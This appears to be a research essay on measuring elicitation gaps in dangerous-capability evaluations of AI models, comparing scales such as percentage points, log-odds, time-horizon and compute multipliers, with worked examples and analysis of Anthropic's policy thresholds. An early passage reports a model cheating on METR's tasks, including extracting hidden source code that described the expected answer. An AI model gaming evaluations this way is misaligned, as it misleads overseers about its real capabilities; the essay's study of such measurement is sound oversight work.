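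On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An evaluator could no longer use the suite to check whether a model had reached the 20-hour level that METR had considered in November, or to reliably measure a 2x elicitation gap for any model whose horizon was already above 8 hours. This ceiling is less obvious than the one on a percentage-point scale, because a fitted curve still produces numbers for lengths that no task in the suite covers.

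Cheating also became a larger problem. In June 2026 METR began measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the treatment of cheating had changed the horizon by only 1.4x and had not affected the verdict.

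When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it ran its capability tests on five tasks instead of the full suite. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR mainly wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should allow METR to measure longer horizons, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that the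 rise in difficulty with length could flatten or steepen beyond the 30 hours their data cover.

Models were weaker at open-ended tasks that needed judgement than at coding. In one such task, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Better elicitation might let a model complete much longer programming tasks but do little for its judgement, so a developer worried about automated AI research would need to measure the elicitation gap separately for coding and for judgement.

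## When the choice of scale can change a verdict

Suppose a developer tests two models on different evaluations. Model A scores 4% against a threshold of 10%, and model B scores 45% against a threshold of 51%. Both tipping points are 6 percentage points, but model A is much further from its threshold on the other three scales.

| Scale | Model A (4% to 10%) | Model B (45% to 51%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6 | 6 |
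| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Horizon multiplier, if β = 0.6 | 5.1x | 1.5x |
| Training compute, if k = 0.5 | 7.1x | 1.6x |

The models and their scores are invented. The first two rows follow from the scores alone, while the other two also depend on the assumed slopes, β and k. A β of 0.6 is realistic for at least one model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR put its horizons at about 12 hours for 50% success and roughly 70 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6 (not METR's calculation). The value of k is more of a guess. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index rises by 0.168 on average for each unit of ln C, so k would be 0.5 only on a benchmark with a slope of about 3, three times that of WinoGrande, the common-sense reasoning benchmark they used to fix their scale.

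A developer could describe model A as "only 6 points" or "a sevenfold increase in training compute" away from its threshold. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither is enough to determine whether the below-threshold verdict is right, because that also depends on the elicitation gap.

### Same evaluation, same verdict

If the evaluator measures the gap on the same model and the same evaluation as the tipping point, the choice of unit can't change the verdict. Let s be the measured score, s* the score with better elicitation and T the threshold. The below-threshold verdict is wrong if s* ≥ T. Now let g be any strictly increasing function that converts scores to another scale. Higher scores always have higher values of g, so s* ≥ T exactly when g(s*) ≥ g(T). Subtracting g(s) from both sides gives:

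g(s*) − g(s) ≥ g(T) − g(s)

The left side is the elicitation gap on the new scale, and the right side is the tipping point. Log-odds meet the condition because they rise with the pass rate. Multipliers also meet it, because they are found by dividing log-odds by a positive slope and exponentiating, and both steps preserve the order.

Suppose better elicitation raises model A from 4% to 8%. The gap is 4 percentage points when 6 are needed to reach the threshold, 0.74 in log-odds when 0.98 is needed, 3.4x in task length when 5.1x is needed, and 4.4x in training compute when 7.1x is needed. Model A stays below the threshold on every scale, so the verdict doesn't change. The apparent margin does depend on the scale, because the model has covered two-thirds of the distance in percentage points but three-quarters in log-odds.

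The proof assumes that the same conversion applies to every score. METR's usual method doesn't meet this condition because it fits a new slope each time, which is why strictly better results could shorten Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

Averaging across tasks can also make the verdict depend on the scale. Suppose a model passes each of two tasks 10% of the time, and a new scaffold raises one to 21% but lowers the other to 1%. The average pass rate rises from 10% to 11%, while the average of the two tasks' log-odds falls by 0.76. This can happen because neither average is an increasing function of the other. The evaluator should use whichever average the threshold is defined on.

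The choice of scale can also affect whether a confidence interval includes the threshold. If model A's 4% represents 4 passes in 100 independent attempts, the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 0.2% to 7.8%, which is below the 10% threshold. If the evaluator instead calculates the interval in log-odds and converts it back, it runs from 1.5% to 10.2%, which includes the threshold. The results differ because both formulas are approximations that assume symmetrical errors, and errors that are symmetrical in percentage points are not symmetrical in log-odds. An exact binomial calculation gives 1.1% to 9.9%, and converting those limits to another unit does not move them across the threshold.

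### Carrying a gap to another model

Evaluators often haven't measured the elicitation gap for the model and evaluation in question, so they borrow a measurement from another model or evaluation. The scale they use to express the borrowed gap can then reverse the verdict.

In METR's 2024 study, better scaffolding raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 38%. If a developer expected model A to gain the same 8 percentage points, its predicted score would rise from 4% to 12%, which would overturn the below-threshold verdict. If the developer instead expected the same gain in log-odds, which is 0.36, the predicted score would rise only to 5.6% and the verdict would not change.

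Log-odds are not always the more reassuring choice. Suppose a gap measured elsewhere took a model from 2% to 6%, and the developer applies it to model B:

| Gap measured elsewhere | Applied to | Adding points | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 38% (8 points, 0.36 log-odds) | Model A, threshold 10% | 12%, overturned | 5.6%, stands |
| 2% to 6% (4 points, 1.14 log-odds) | Model B, threshold 51% | 49%, stands | 72%, overturned |

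The proof doesn't apply here because the gap and the tipping point start from different scores. Going from 4% to 5% adds about 0.23 in log-odds, but going from 30% to 31% adds only about 0.05. Adding points therefore predicts a larger improvement than adding log-odds when the borrowed gap comes from the middle of the scale and the new model is near the bottom. The reverse is true when the gap comes from the bottom and the new model is in the middle. Developers should commit to a unit before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterwards can sometimes let them choose the verdict.

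The two scales disagree less as the starting scores get closer, and they agree when the starting scores are equal. A rise from 5% to 7% is the same size in log-odds as one from 30% to 38%, but it is only 2 points. If the developer applies this smaller rise to model A, it will predict a score of 6% using points or 5.6% using log-odds, and neither changes the verdict. A gap is therefore safer to borrow from an evaluation where the model had a similar starting score, at least with respect to the choice of scale.

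Horizon multipliers give the same prediction as log-odds if the slope, β, is the same in both places. With a β of 0.6, the rise from 30% to 38% is a horizon multiplier of 1.8x. If model A's β is 1.0, that multiplier raises its score to 7.0%, instead of the 5.6% predicted using log-odds.

A borrowed multiplier can also mislead when the two models' horizons are far apart. Suppose better elicitation raises an old model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15, a multiplier of 3.75x. The same multiplier would take a new model from 6 hours to 22.5, above the 20-hour level that METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks, so the old model may have improved only slightly, and the prediction could be far too high.

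### Effects that depend on the scale

Medical researchers have the same problem when a treatment's effect differs between groups. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example where treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The outcome rises by 5 in both groups, but it doubles in the first and grows by a third in the second. More generally, *Quantifying and reducing inequity in average treatment effect estimation* notes that if groups start with different risks, the treatment's effect must differ between them on at least one scale. So if an elicitation technique has any effect, it can't help models A and B equally in both percentage points and log-odds.

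The choice of scale also affects which characteristics researchers must adjust for when they apply a result to new patients. According to *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, applying a difference in risk requires adjusting only for characteristics that change that difference and are more common in one population than the other. Applying an odds ratio may also require adjusting for characteristics that don't change the treatment's effect.

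Psychologists call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people try to remember something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall, measured as the chance of a correct answer, falls by more in one condition. People could be losing information faster in that condition, equally fast in both, or faster in the other, depending on the curve that relates the chance of a correct answer to the amount of information in memory.

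If researchers know only that the curve rises, they can rely only on crossover interactions, in which one factor reverses the order of the results for the other. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) reviewed 66 interactions published in a psychology journal in 2008 and classed only four as impossible to remove by changing the scale. In their example of the problem, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h on a 100 km drive saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

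Claims that a scaffold helps strong models more than weak ones often describe removable interactions, which a change of scale can eliminate. If a scaffold raises model A from 4% to 10% and model B from 45% to 60%, model B gains more in percentage points (15 against 6) but less in log-odds (0.61 against 0.98). If the scaffold instead raised model A's score and lowered model B's, the changes would have opposite signs on any scale that preserves the order of scores. Whether a model has reached its threshold on a single evaluation also depends only on order, so the choice of scale can't change the answer. To apply a gap measured in one setting to another, the evaluator has to decide which differences are equal, and the order of the scores doesn't determine that.

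Even the ranking of two elicitation techniques can change with the starting score. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* shows this for two medical treatments, whose average effects in log-odds switch places as the patients' starting risk changes. For example, suppose one scaffold adds 1.0 to the log-odds on every task, while another adds 2.2 on half the tasks and nothing on the rest:

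| Starting pass rate on every task | With the first scaffold | With the second scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 70% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 8.8% |

(These figures are illustrative.) An evaluator who picks the scaffold that does better on easy tasks would therefore choose the worse one for hard tasks. Converting the gains to log-odds doesn't help, because the second scaffold's gain, calculated from the average pass rates, is 0.85 in the first row and 1.55 in the second.

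### What counts as a large gap

A tipping point of 6 points is large if better elicitation usually adds 2 points, and small if it usually adds 20. To call a gap "small" or a distance "large enough", a developer needs a reference distribution, meaning a collection of elicitation gaps found in practice. The developer could then report what share of those gaps would have been big enough to overturn the verdict.

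The reference distribution has to be in the same unit as the tipping point, and the choice of unit can change the share of gaps that would overturn a verdict. Suppose the distribution contains only the two borrowed gaps, 30% to 38% and 2% to 6%. In percentage points, only the first gap is larger than the 6 points that each model needs. In log-odds, only the second is larger than model A's tipping point, but both are larger than model B's. The share of gaps that would overturn model B's verdict is therefore 50% in percentage points and 100% in log-odds.

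Real data are scarce. METR's 2024 study found gains of 26 and 8 points. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, larger token budgets added 0.3, 1.3, 11.7 and 11.9 points on the four benchmarks that report pass rates. Starace found differences of 3 and 28 points between the best and worst scaffolds for one model. Five of these eight gaps are larger than 6 points, which suggests a 6-point margin is not very reassuring. But the gaps come from tests with different starting scores, and a model at 4% might gain much less. In log-odds, METR's two gains are 2.10 and 0.36. Both are larger than model B's tipping point, but only the first is larger than model A's.

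Davidson and colleagues' survey is the nearest thing to a reference distribution. In it, most techniques improved performance more than a 5x increase in training compute would. A single technique could therefore easily change model B's verdict, which has a tipping point of only 1.6x. Model A's tipping point of 7.1x is harder to judge, because the survey's summary doesn't show how many techniques fall between 5x and 7.1x.

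The survey compares models with and without a published technique, but a developer needs to estimate the gap that remains after a competent evaluator has used many of the standard techniques. That gap should usually be smaller than the one the survey measures, although several missed techniques could add up.

Retesting models after release would give a better reference distribution. Researchers could compare the developer's original score with the best score anyone later achieved with the same model on the same evaluation. They would need to publish both pass rates, so that others could convert the gap to any scale, and the time between the tests, since later testers can use techniques that didn't exist when the developer made its decision.

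### Errors in the slope

Model A's tipping point is a horizon multiplier of 5.1x if β is 0.6, but 7.1x if β is 0.5 and 4.1x if β is 0.7. Over the same range of β, model B's tipping point falls only from 1.6x to 1.4x. The multiplier is exp(L/β), where L is the tipping point in log-odds, so an error in β changes the multiplier more when L is large.

If the evaluator converts both the gap and the tipping point from log-odds with the same slope, an error in the slope can't change which is larger. It can change the verdict if the evaluator compares a converted tipping point with a directly measured multiplier. For example, a measured gap of 5x would overturn model A's verdict if the slope β is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5.

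Differences of this size occur in practice. METR's March 2026 note includes several ways of analysing the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, that imply different slopes:

| Method | β | Model A's tipping point | Model B's tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope fitted to this model alone | 0.60 | 5.1x | 1.5x |
| The same, using private tasks only | 0.65 | 4.5x | 1.4x |
| One slope shared by all models | 0.84 | 3.2x | 1.3x |

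These slopes are approximate, calculated from METR's published horizons. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of METR's total, cut the model's 50% horizon by 40% but changed the slope only slightly. Using a single shared slope changed the slope more and would leave model A with a much smaller margin. This method also best predicted results on unseen tasks.

Slopes for training compute are even less certain. Ho and colleagues used theirs to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their central estimate was a 6x reduction each year, but the estimate was 4x with the slope from the Llama 2 models and 20x with the slope from Llama 3.1. Allowing for statistical error widened the range to 1x to 50x. A shallower slope raises the estimate because extra compute then explains less of the past improvement and algorithms explain more, and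 because each unit of algorithmic improvement is equivalent to more compute.

An evaluator can check whether the assumed values of β and k are consistent with each other. Together they imply that the horizon grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power k/β, which is 0.83 in the example. Ho and colleagues also fitted a line relating their capability scores to METR's horizons. Combining that line with their average compute slope gives a power of about 0.62, though they did not do this calculation themselves. If β is 0.6, k would then be about 0.37, and model A's tipping point would be 14x training compute instead of 7.1x. This check is rough because the line compares models that differ in much more than compute, but it shows that a plausible choice of slope can double the apparent margin.

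The available tasks also limit how large a horizon multiplier an evaluator can measure. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, so an evaluator could use it to check whether better elicitation had reached model A's tipping point of 5.1x only if the model's starting horizon was about three hours or less.

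## Which scale carries a gap from one evaluation to another

An elicitation gap borrowed from another evaluation can change a threshold verdict when expressed in percentage points but not when expressed in log-odds, so a developer needs to know which scale to trust. Evaluators can test a scale by checking whether the same elicitation method gives roughly the same gap on that scale across different evaluations and models.

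Researchers already apply gaps from one evaluation to another without such a test. Gringras and Salahshoor give an illustration that starts with a model that solves 80.8% of the tasks in a coding benchmark. They then multiply the fractions of performance that remain after different changes for the worse, such as 0.53 for a weaker scaffold and 0.69 for missing tools. The result is about 12% of frontier capability. But the fractions come from different comparisons, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that four of the fractions also reflect a change of model.

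### How to run the test

1. Run one model on several evaluations, with the ordinary setup and with a better one.
2. Set one evaluation aside and average the gaps from the others, separately in each unit.
3. Add the average gap to the model's ordinary score on the evaluation set aside, and convert the result to a pass rate.
4. Compare this prediction with the pass rate the model actually reached. Repeat with each evaluation set aside in turn.

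An evaluator can run the same test across models by keeping the evaluation fixed and setting aside one model at a time.

Spreads in the original units are not comparable, so each scale's predictions need to be converted to pass rates. Gaps of 2x to 20x in training compute look more varied than gaps of 5 to 15 percentage points, but they may predict scores better on a benchmark where extra compute makes little difference. The direction of the errors also matters, because a prediction that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

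To test whether a gap expressed as a multiple of compute or task length carries over, the evaluator also needs to know how steeply scores on the held-out evaluation change with that quantity. Results from other models with the ordinary setup can provide this slope without revealing the gap being predicted.

### Minerva on four benchmarks

Published results allow a rough version of this test. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by training Google's PaLM models further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. They also used majority voting, where the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. They tested the models on school mathematics problems (MATH), undergraduate science problems from MIT courses (OCWCourses), simpler word problems (GSM8k) and multiple-choice questions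 in science and mathematics (MMLU-STEM).

These are the results for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters. "Before" is PaLM, and "after" is Minerva with majority voting.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Points | Log-odds | Compute, straight line | Compute, log-odds line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% | 25.4% | 23.9 | 3.11 | 1,200,000x | 1,100x |
| OCWCourses | 1.5% | 12.5% | 11.0 | 2.24 | 2,400x | 330x |
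| GSM8k | 4.1% | 28.4% | 24.3 | 2.23 | 6x | 15x |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0% | 43.4% | 21.4 | 1.00 | 12x | 13x |

The scores come from Lewkowycz and colleagues, and the first compute column comes from Davidson and colleagues. The other columns and all the predictions below are new calculations from the published scores.

The largest gain is 2.2 times the smallest in percentage points and 3.1 times in log-odds. Davidson and colleagues' compute multiples differ by a factor of 200,000. Comparing their logarithms is fairer, since log-odds are also logarithms, but the largest logarithm is still 7.8 times the smallest.

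Much of that spread comes from the straight line that Davidson and colleagues fitted to PaLM's scores. On MATH, PaLM improves only from 1.5% to 8.8% between 8 billion and 540 billion parameters, so the line reaches 25.4% only far beyond the data. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds instead shrinks the MATH gain by a factor of about 1,000, to about 1,100x. The largest logarithm is then only 2.7 times the smallest.

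Setting each benchmark aside in turn gives these average errors, in percentage points of predicted pass rate:

| Unit of the borrowed gap | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6.1 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Log-odds | 13.7 | 14.1 | 14.0 |

Percentage points do better at every size. Compute multiples do worse than both for the smallest model. Their average error there is about 23 points using the log-odds line and 35 using the straight line. The straight line predicts a GSM8k score above 100%, which this calculation caps at 100%.

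For the smallest model, most of the difference in error between percentage points and log-odds comes from MMLU-STEM, where PaLM's score of 22% is no better than guessing, so its log-odds don't measure its ability. Adding the average log-odds gain from the other three benchmarks predicts a score of 78%, but the model reached 43%. Without MMLU-STEM, the average errors for this model are nearly the same, at 8.7 points using percentage points and 9.4 using log-odds.

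The MATH and OCWCourses results also show a limit of both units. The model started at 1.5% on each benchmark but finished at 25.4% on MATH and 12.5% on OCWCourses. Any scale that converts scores the same way on both benchmarks will give MATH the larger gain. Only a scale with a separate slope for each benchmark, such as training compute or task length, could make the two gains equal, and training compute does not do so here.

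A developer who used the average gap from the other benchmarks would have underestimated the MATH score at every model size, by 5 to 21 points using percentage points and 17 to 28 using log-odds. This is possibly because the extra training suited MATH especially well. Its problems are written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that Lewkowycz and colleagues took care to preserve in their training data. In a threshold decision, a developer could similarly underestimate a dangerous capability by using the average gap from less closely related tasks when an attacker could fine-tune the model for the dangerous task itself.

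### From one Minerva model to another

The same scores allow a test across models. Suppose an evaluator had measured the gap on the 62-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the score of the 8-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Prediction from points | Prediction from log-odds | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 40.5% | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| OCWCourses | 19.1% | 6.9% | 12.5% |
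| GSM8k | 39.6% | 15.9% | 28.4% |
| MMLU-STEM | 46.4% | 43.3% | 43.4% |

GSM8k is closest to the case of a developer whose model scores 4% and who borrows a gap from the middle of the scale. The larger model rose from 33% to 68.5%. The smaller one started at 4.1% and ended about halfway between the percentage-point and log-odds predictions. The percentage-point predictions were too high on every benchmark, and the log-odds predictions were too low, though only slightly on MMLU-STEM.

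In the other direction, from the smaller model to the larger, predictions in percentage points are too low on all four benchmarks and predictions in log-odds are too high. The average errors are almost the same, at 9.0 and 8.6 points. A cautious evaluator could therefore calculate both and use the higher one.

This doesn't always work. When the gap from the 62-billion-parameter model is used to predict the 540-billion-parameter model's score, the actual score falls outside the range between the two predictions on three of the four benchmarks, and on OCWCourses it is higher than both. This comparison is less fair, because Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the largest model on 26 billion additional tokens and the middle one on 109 billion, and used fewer votes for the largest model on MATH and GSM8k.

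On a single benchmark, compute multiples can't help an evaluator choose between percentage points and log-odds. The evaluator converts the gap into compute and back using the same slope, so the slope cancels. A straight line fitted to the scores therefore gives the same prediction as percentage points, and a line fitted to their log-odds gives the same prediction as log-odds.

Minerva is a single, old intervention, tested mostly on mathematical benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the extra training used about 10% as much compute as the original training, far more than most elicitation techniques use. The extra training may have given the models new mathematical ability as well as drawing out ability they already had.

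### Ten attempts instead of one

McFadyen and colleagues provide more recent evidence. They compared giving a model one long attempt at each task with dividing the same total number of tokens among ten shorter attempts. With ten attempts, a task counted as solved if any of them succeeded. These are averages across six models:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
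|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 0.29 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 0.77 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 1.29 |

(The log-odds are conversions from the published pass rates.)

The largest gain is about ten times the smallest in both log-odds and percentage points. All the starting scores are between 41% and 68%, where the two units behave similarly, so floor and ceiling effects can't explain much of the difference. Some of it would remain on any common scale that rises with the pass rate. The rise on TerminalBench, from 65.7% to 72.0%, contains the whole rise on SWE-Bench Pro, from 67.3% to 70.1%, so it must be larger.

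The kind of task seems to matter more than the scale. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the model answers questions without tools. On the other three, it works in a computing environment, and each attempt uses many more tokens. Ten attempts began to outperform a single attempt at a total budget of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

Predicting each benchmark's gain from the other four gives an average error of 11.8 points when gains are measured in percentage points and 10.5 when they are measured in log-odds. Predicting only from benchmarks of the same kind reduces these errors to 5.2 and 5.7. Using similar benchmarks therefore helped much more than changing the scale. With only five benchmarks, this is suggestive at best, although the division into two kinds is McFadyen and colleagues' own.

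Some elicitation methods carry over better than others. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers within one attempt, the gains ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The largest gain was less than three times the smallest in points, and about three times in log-odds. But the gains also depended on whether the model learned if each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were much closer, at 16.0 and 12.7.

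The benefit of ten attempts also varied between models, and newer models tended to gain less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt, even though the average across all six models rose. No change of scale can make a loss for one model equal to a gain for another.

### Token budgets and time horizons

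Larger token budgets show the opposite pattern, since newer models often gain more from them. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many percentage points each model gained from a tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun to solve tasks. The gain rose strongly with release date on AISI's short cybersecurity challenges and fairly strongly on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. It had little relationship to release date on the other three benchmarks.

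AISI also expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. At the frontier, the horizon grew from about 2 hours to 14. The second gain is more than three times the first in hours, but the multipliers are similar, at about 6x and 7x.

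AISI's other results complicate this apparently good evidence for horizon multipliers. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the multiplier has been growing. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that frontier horizons double every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one. If the trend is 60% steeper, the multiplier doubles every four to five months (a calculation from these figures, not AISI's). A developer who used a multiplier from a model five months older would therefore underestimate the new model's horizon by about half.

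The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on the longest tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The suite therefore can't show how quickly their success rates would fall on longer tasks.

Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time it takes people. This is a reason to expect larger budgets to multiply horizons, since a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. If tokens were the only limit and the relationship were exactly proportional, 20 times the budget would let a model complete tasks 20 times as long. The measured multipliers of 6x and 7x suggest that ability also limits the models.

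The multiplier probably won't carry over to other domains. Larger budgets barely helped on SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench, and METR found only a modest benefit from them when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. In its earlier cybersecurity study, AISI also warned that the results might not apply elsewhere.

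METR's summary of its broader comparison of time horizons across domains reports similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons. This gives some support to borrowing multipliers and is evidence against borrowing limits in hours. If a new generation of models doubles the horizon in two domains, the multiplier is the same in both, even if one horizon is in minutes and the other in hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a 20-hour limit chosen for software would mean something very different elsewhere. But the study compares different models, and progress between models comes largely from better training, so it doesn't show that a new prompt or a larger budget would multiply horizons equally in every domain.

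### What would make each scale work

A gap measured in log-odds should carry over from one evaluation to another if better elicitation acts like added ability that helps on every task. Larger token budgets often don't work that way. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million. The success rate below that budget was zero, so no finite gain in log-odds describes the change. Log-odds could plausibly still work for the rest of the gap, such as the effect of a better prompt, once evaluators provide enough tokens, but the token-budget studies do not test this.

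The best evidence for compute multiples is Davidson and colleagues' second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which was between 1.2x and 2x on seven of eight datasets. A multiple taken from one of those seven would rarely be far wrong for another. But all seven consist of multiple-choice questions, and the effect was small on each. Other techniques varied much more. Giving the model solved examples was equivalent to about 2x the compute on two benchmarks and more than 26x on a third. Letting it look up similar text in a database was equivalent to 43x on one dataset and had almost no effect on two others. On a fourth, it was equivalent to at least 8x for a small model and at least 17x for a larger one. Part of this variation may arise because extra compute improves scores more on some evaluations than on others. Each evaluation therefore needs its own scaling curve, which few dangerous-capability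 tests have.

Horizon multipliers need human completion times. The Minerva benchmarks don't provide these, and neither do most of the benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' study, so horizon multipliers can't be compared with the other scales in either test. The most direct evidence for them is AISI's cybersecurity results, which cover only one domain.

Percentage points did well in these comparisons partly because the starting scores were fairly similar. Those scores ranged from 1.5% to 22% for the smallest Minerva model, and from 41.7% to 67.3% for the single long attempts. Only the GSM8k comparison between the two Minerva models tests the harder case, where a gap measured in the middle of the scale is applied to a model near the bottom. Predictions in both units were off by more than 11 points there.

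The evidence is therefore too limited to choose a scale for borrowing gaps. Even the smallest average error in these tests, 5.2 points, is almost as large as a 6-point tipping point, so evaluators could not use a borrowed gap to settle a close decision in any unit. A borrowed gap may still be useful when the margin is much larger, especially if the gap comes from a recent model on similar tasks with a similar starting score. To improve the evidence, evaluators would need to apply the same elicitation method to several dangerous-capability suites and several generations of models, and publish the results and human completion times for each task.

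## How the wording of a threshold limits the choice of unit

A developer can state an elicitation gap in a different unit from the threshold's and convert between the two. If it uses the same conversion throughout, the verdict on a single evaluation won't change. But most conversions need a slope, the rate at which one quantity changes with the other, and some thresholds are worded so that no slope can convert the gap into their terms. Successive versions of Anthropic's policy have expressed thresholds as pass rates, multiples of compute, task lengths and the pace of AI progress.

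### The 6x buffer and the one-in-ten rule

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute, meaning that its tests should trigger while a model was still that far below the level of real concern. Effective compute is roughly the training compute a developer would have needed to produce an equally good model without any improvements in technique. Anthropic would repeat the tests after every 4x increase, so a model just under the trigger at one test could be up to 4x past it by the next.

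In that worst case, only 6/4, or 1.5x, remains for anything the testers missed. METR's 8-point gain from better scaffolding in 2024, which converts very roughly to 2x, would have used it up. (These comparisons are not Anthropic's.)

Besides using the buffer, Anthropic guarded against weak elicitation by counting a model as dangerous if post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the training budget would make it so. The 1% limits how much an attacker spends but doesn't limit how much the model improves. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, most techniques were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, and they usually cost less than that limit. The buffer could not absorb most of the gap, so the evaluators had to find it during testing.

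For dangerous autonomy, Anthropic expressed the trigger as a pass rate of half of the tasks, where one success in ten tries was enough to pass a task. It set the bar at one in ten because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved to a much higher one, which is a claim about the elicitation gap. It chose half of the tasks as a conservative level to "implement" the 6x buffer, but didn't show how that level corresponded to the buffer.

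### Whether the two statements agree

To compare them, suppose a model has the same chance of success on every try at every task. If that chance is 6.7%, the model has a 50% chance of passing each task and, with five tasks, a 50% chance of reaching the trigger.

The policy doesn't clearly state what success rate per try would be a real concern. If it is 50%, the rule allows for a gain of 2.63 in log-odds, from −2.63 at 6.7% to zero at 50%. For 6x compute to produce that gain, log-odds would have to rise by about 3.4 (2.63/log₁₀ 6) for every tenfold increase in compute.

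That is steep compared with METR's 2024 study, where switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 raised the score from about 12% to 38%. If that switch represents ten times the compute, the study suggests a rise of about 1.5. At that rate, the allowance of 2.63 corresponds to about 57x compute instead of 6x, and the pass-rate rule is far more cautious than the buffer. But METR's scores are averages over varied tasks, which tend to understate the slope on a single task, so the real mismatch may be smaller.

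It also depends on the assumption of 50%:

| Where real concern begins | Success per try | Allowance in log-odds | Rise per tenfold compute that would make it 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of passing all five tasks under the one-in-ten rule | 18.5% | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Half of all tries succeed | 50% | 2.63 | 3.4 |
| Four in five tries succeed | 80% | 4.02 | 5.2 |

All the figures are new calculations. In the first row, the two statements agree almost exactly with the rough slope from METR's study, though this may be luck. The policy defines the dangerous level as a "50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks. If that means half of all tries, the second row applies. If it means half of the tasks under the one-in-ten rule, the trigger and the dangerous level are the same, so there is no buffer.

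If a model reached the trigger before the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could then write new tests and continue if it found that the original test had created a buffer of more than 6x and that the model was not close to being dangerous. By this standard, the test would have been too cautious if the buffer was 57x, but exactly right if the slope was 3.4 log-odds per tenfold increase. The policy did not specify the slope, so the same test results could support either conclusion.

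Whether a model reaches the trigger also depends on how its successes are distributed across the tasks. A model that always succeeds on two tasks and never on the other three has an average success rate of 40% but doesn't reach the trigger. One that succeeds 20% of the time on three tasks and never on the other two averages only 12%, yet it has about a 71% chance of reaching it. An evaluator who knew only that better elicitation had raised the average by ten percentage points could not tell whether it had changed the outcome.

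### Compute, months and hours in version 2

Anthropic dropped both the 6x buffer and the 1% allowance in October 2024. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic had concluded that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer to require. It also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

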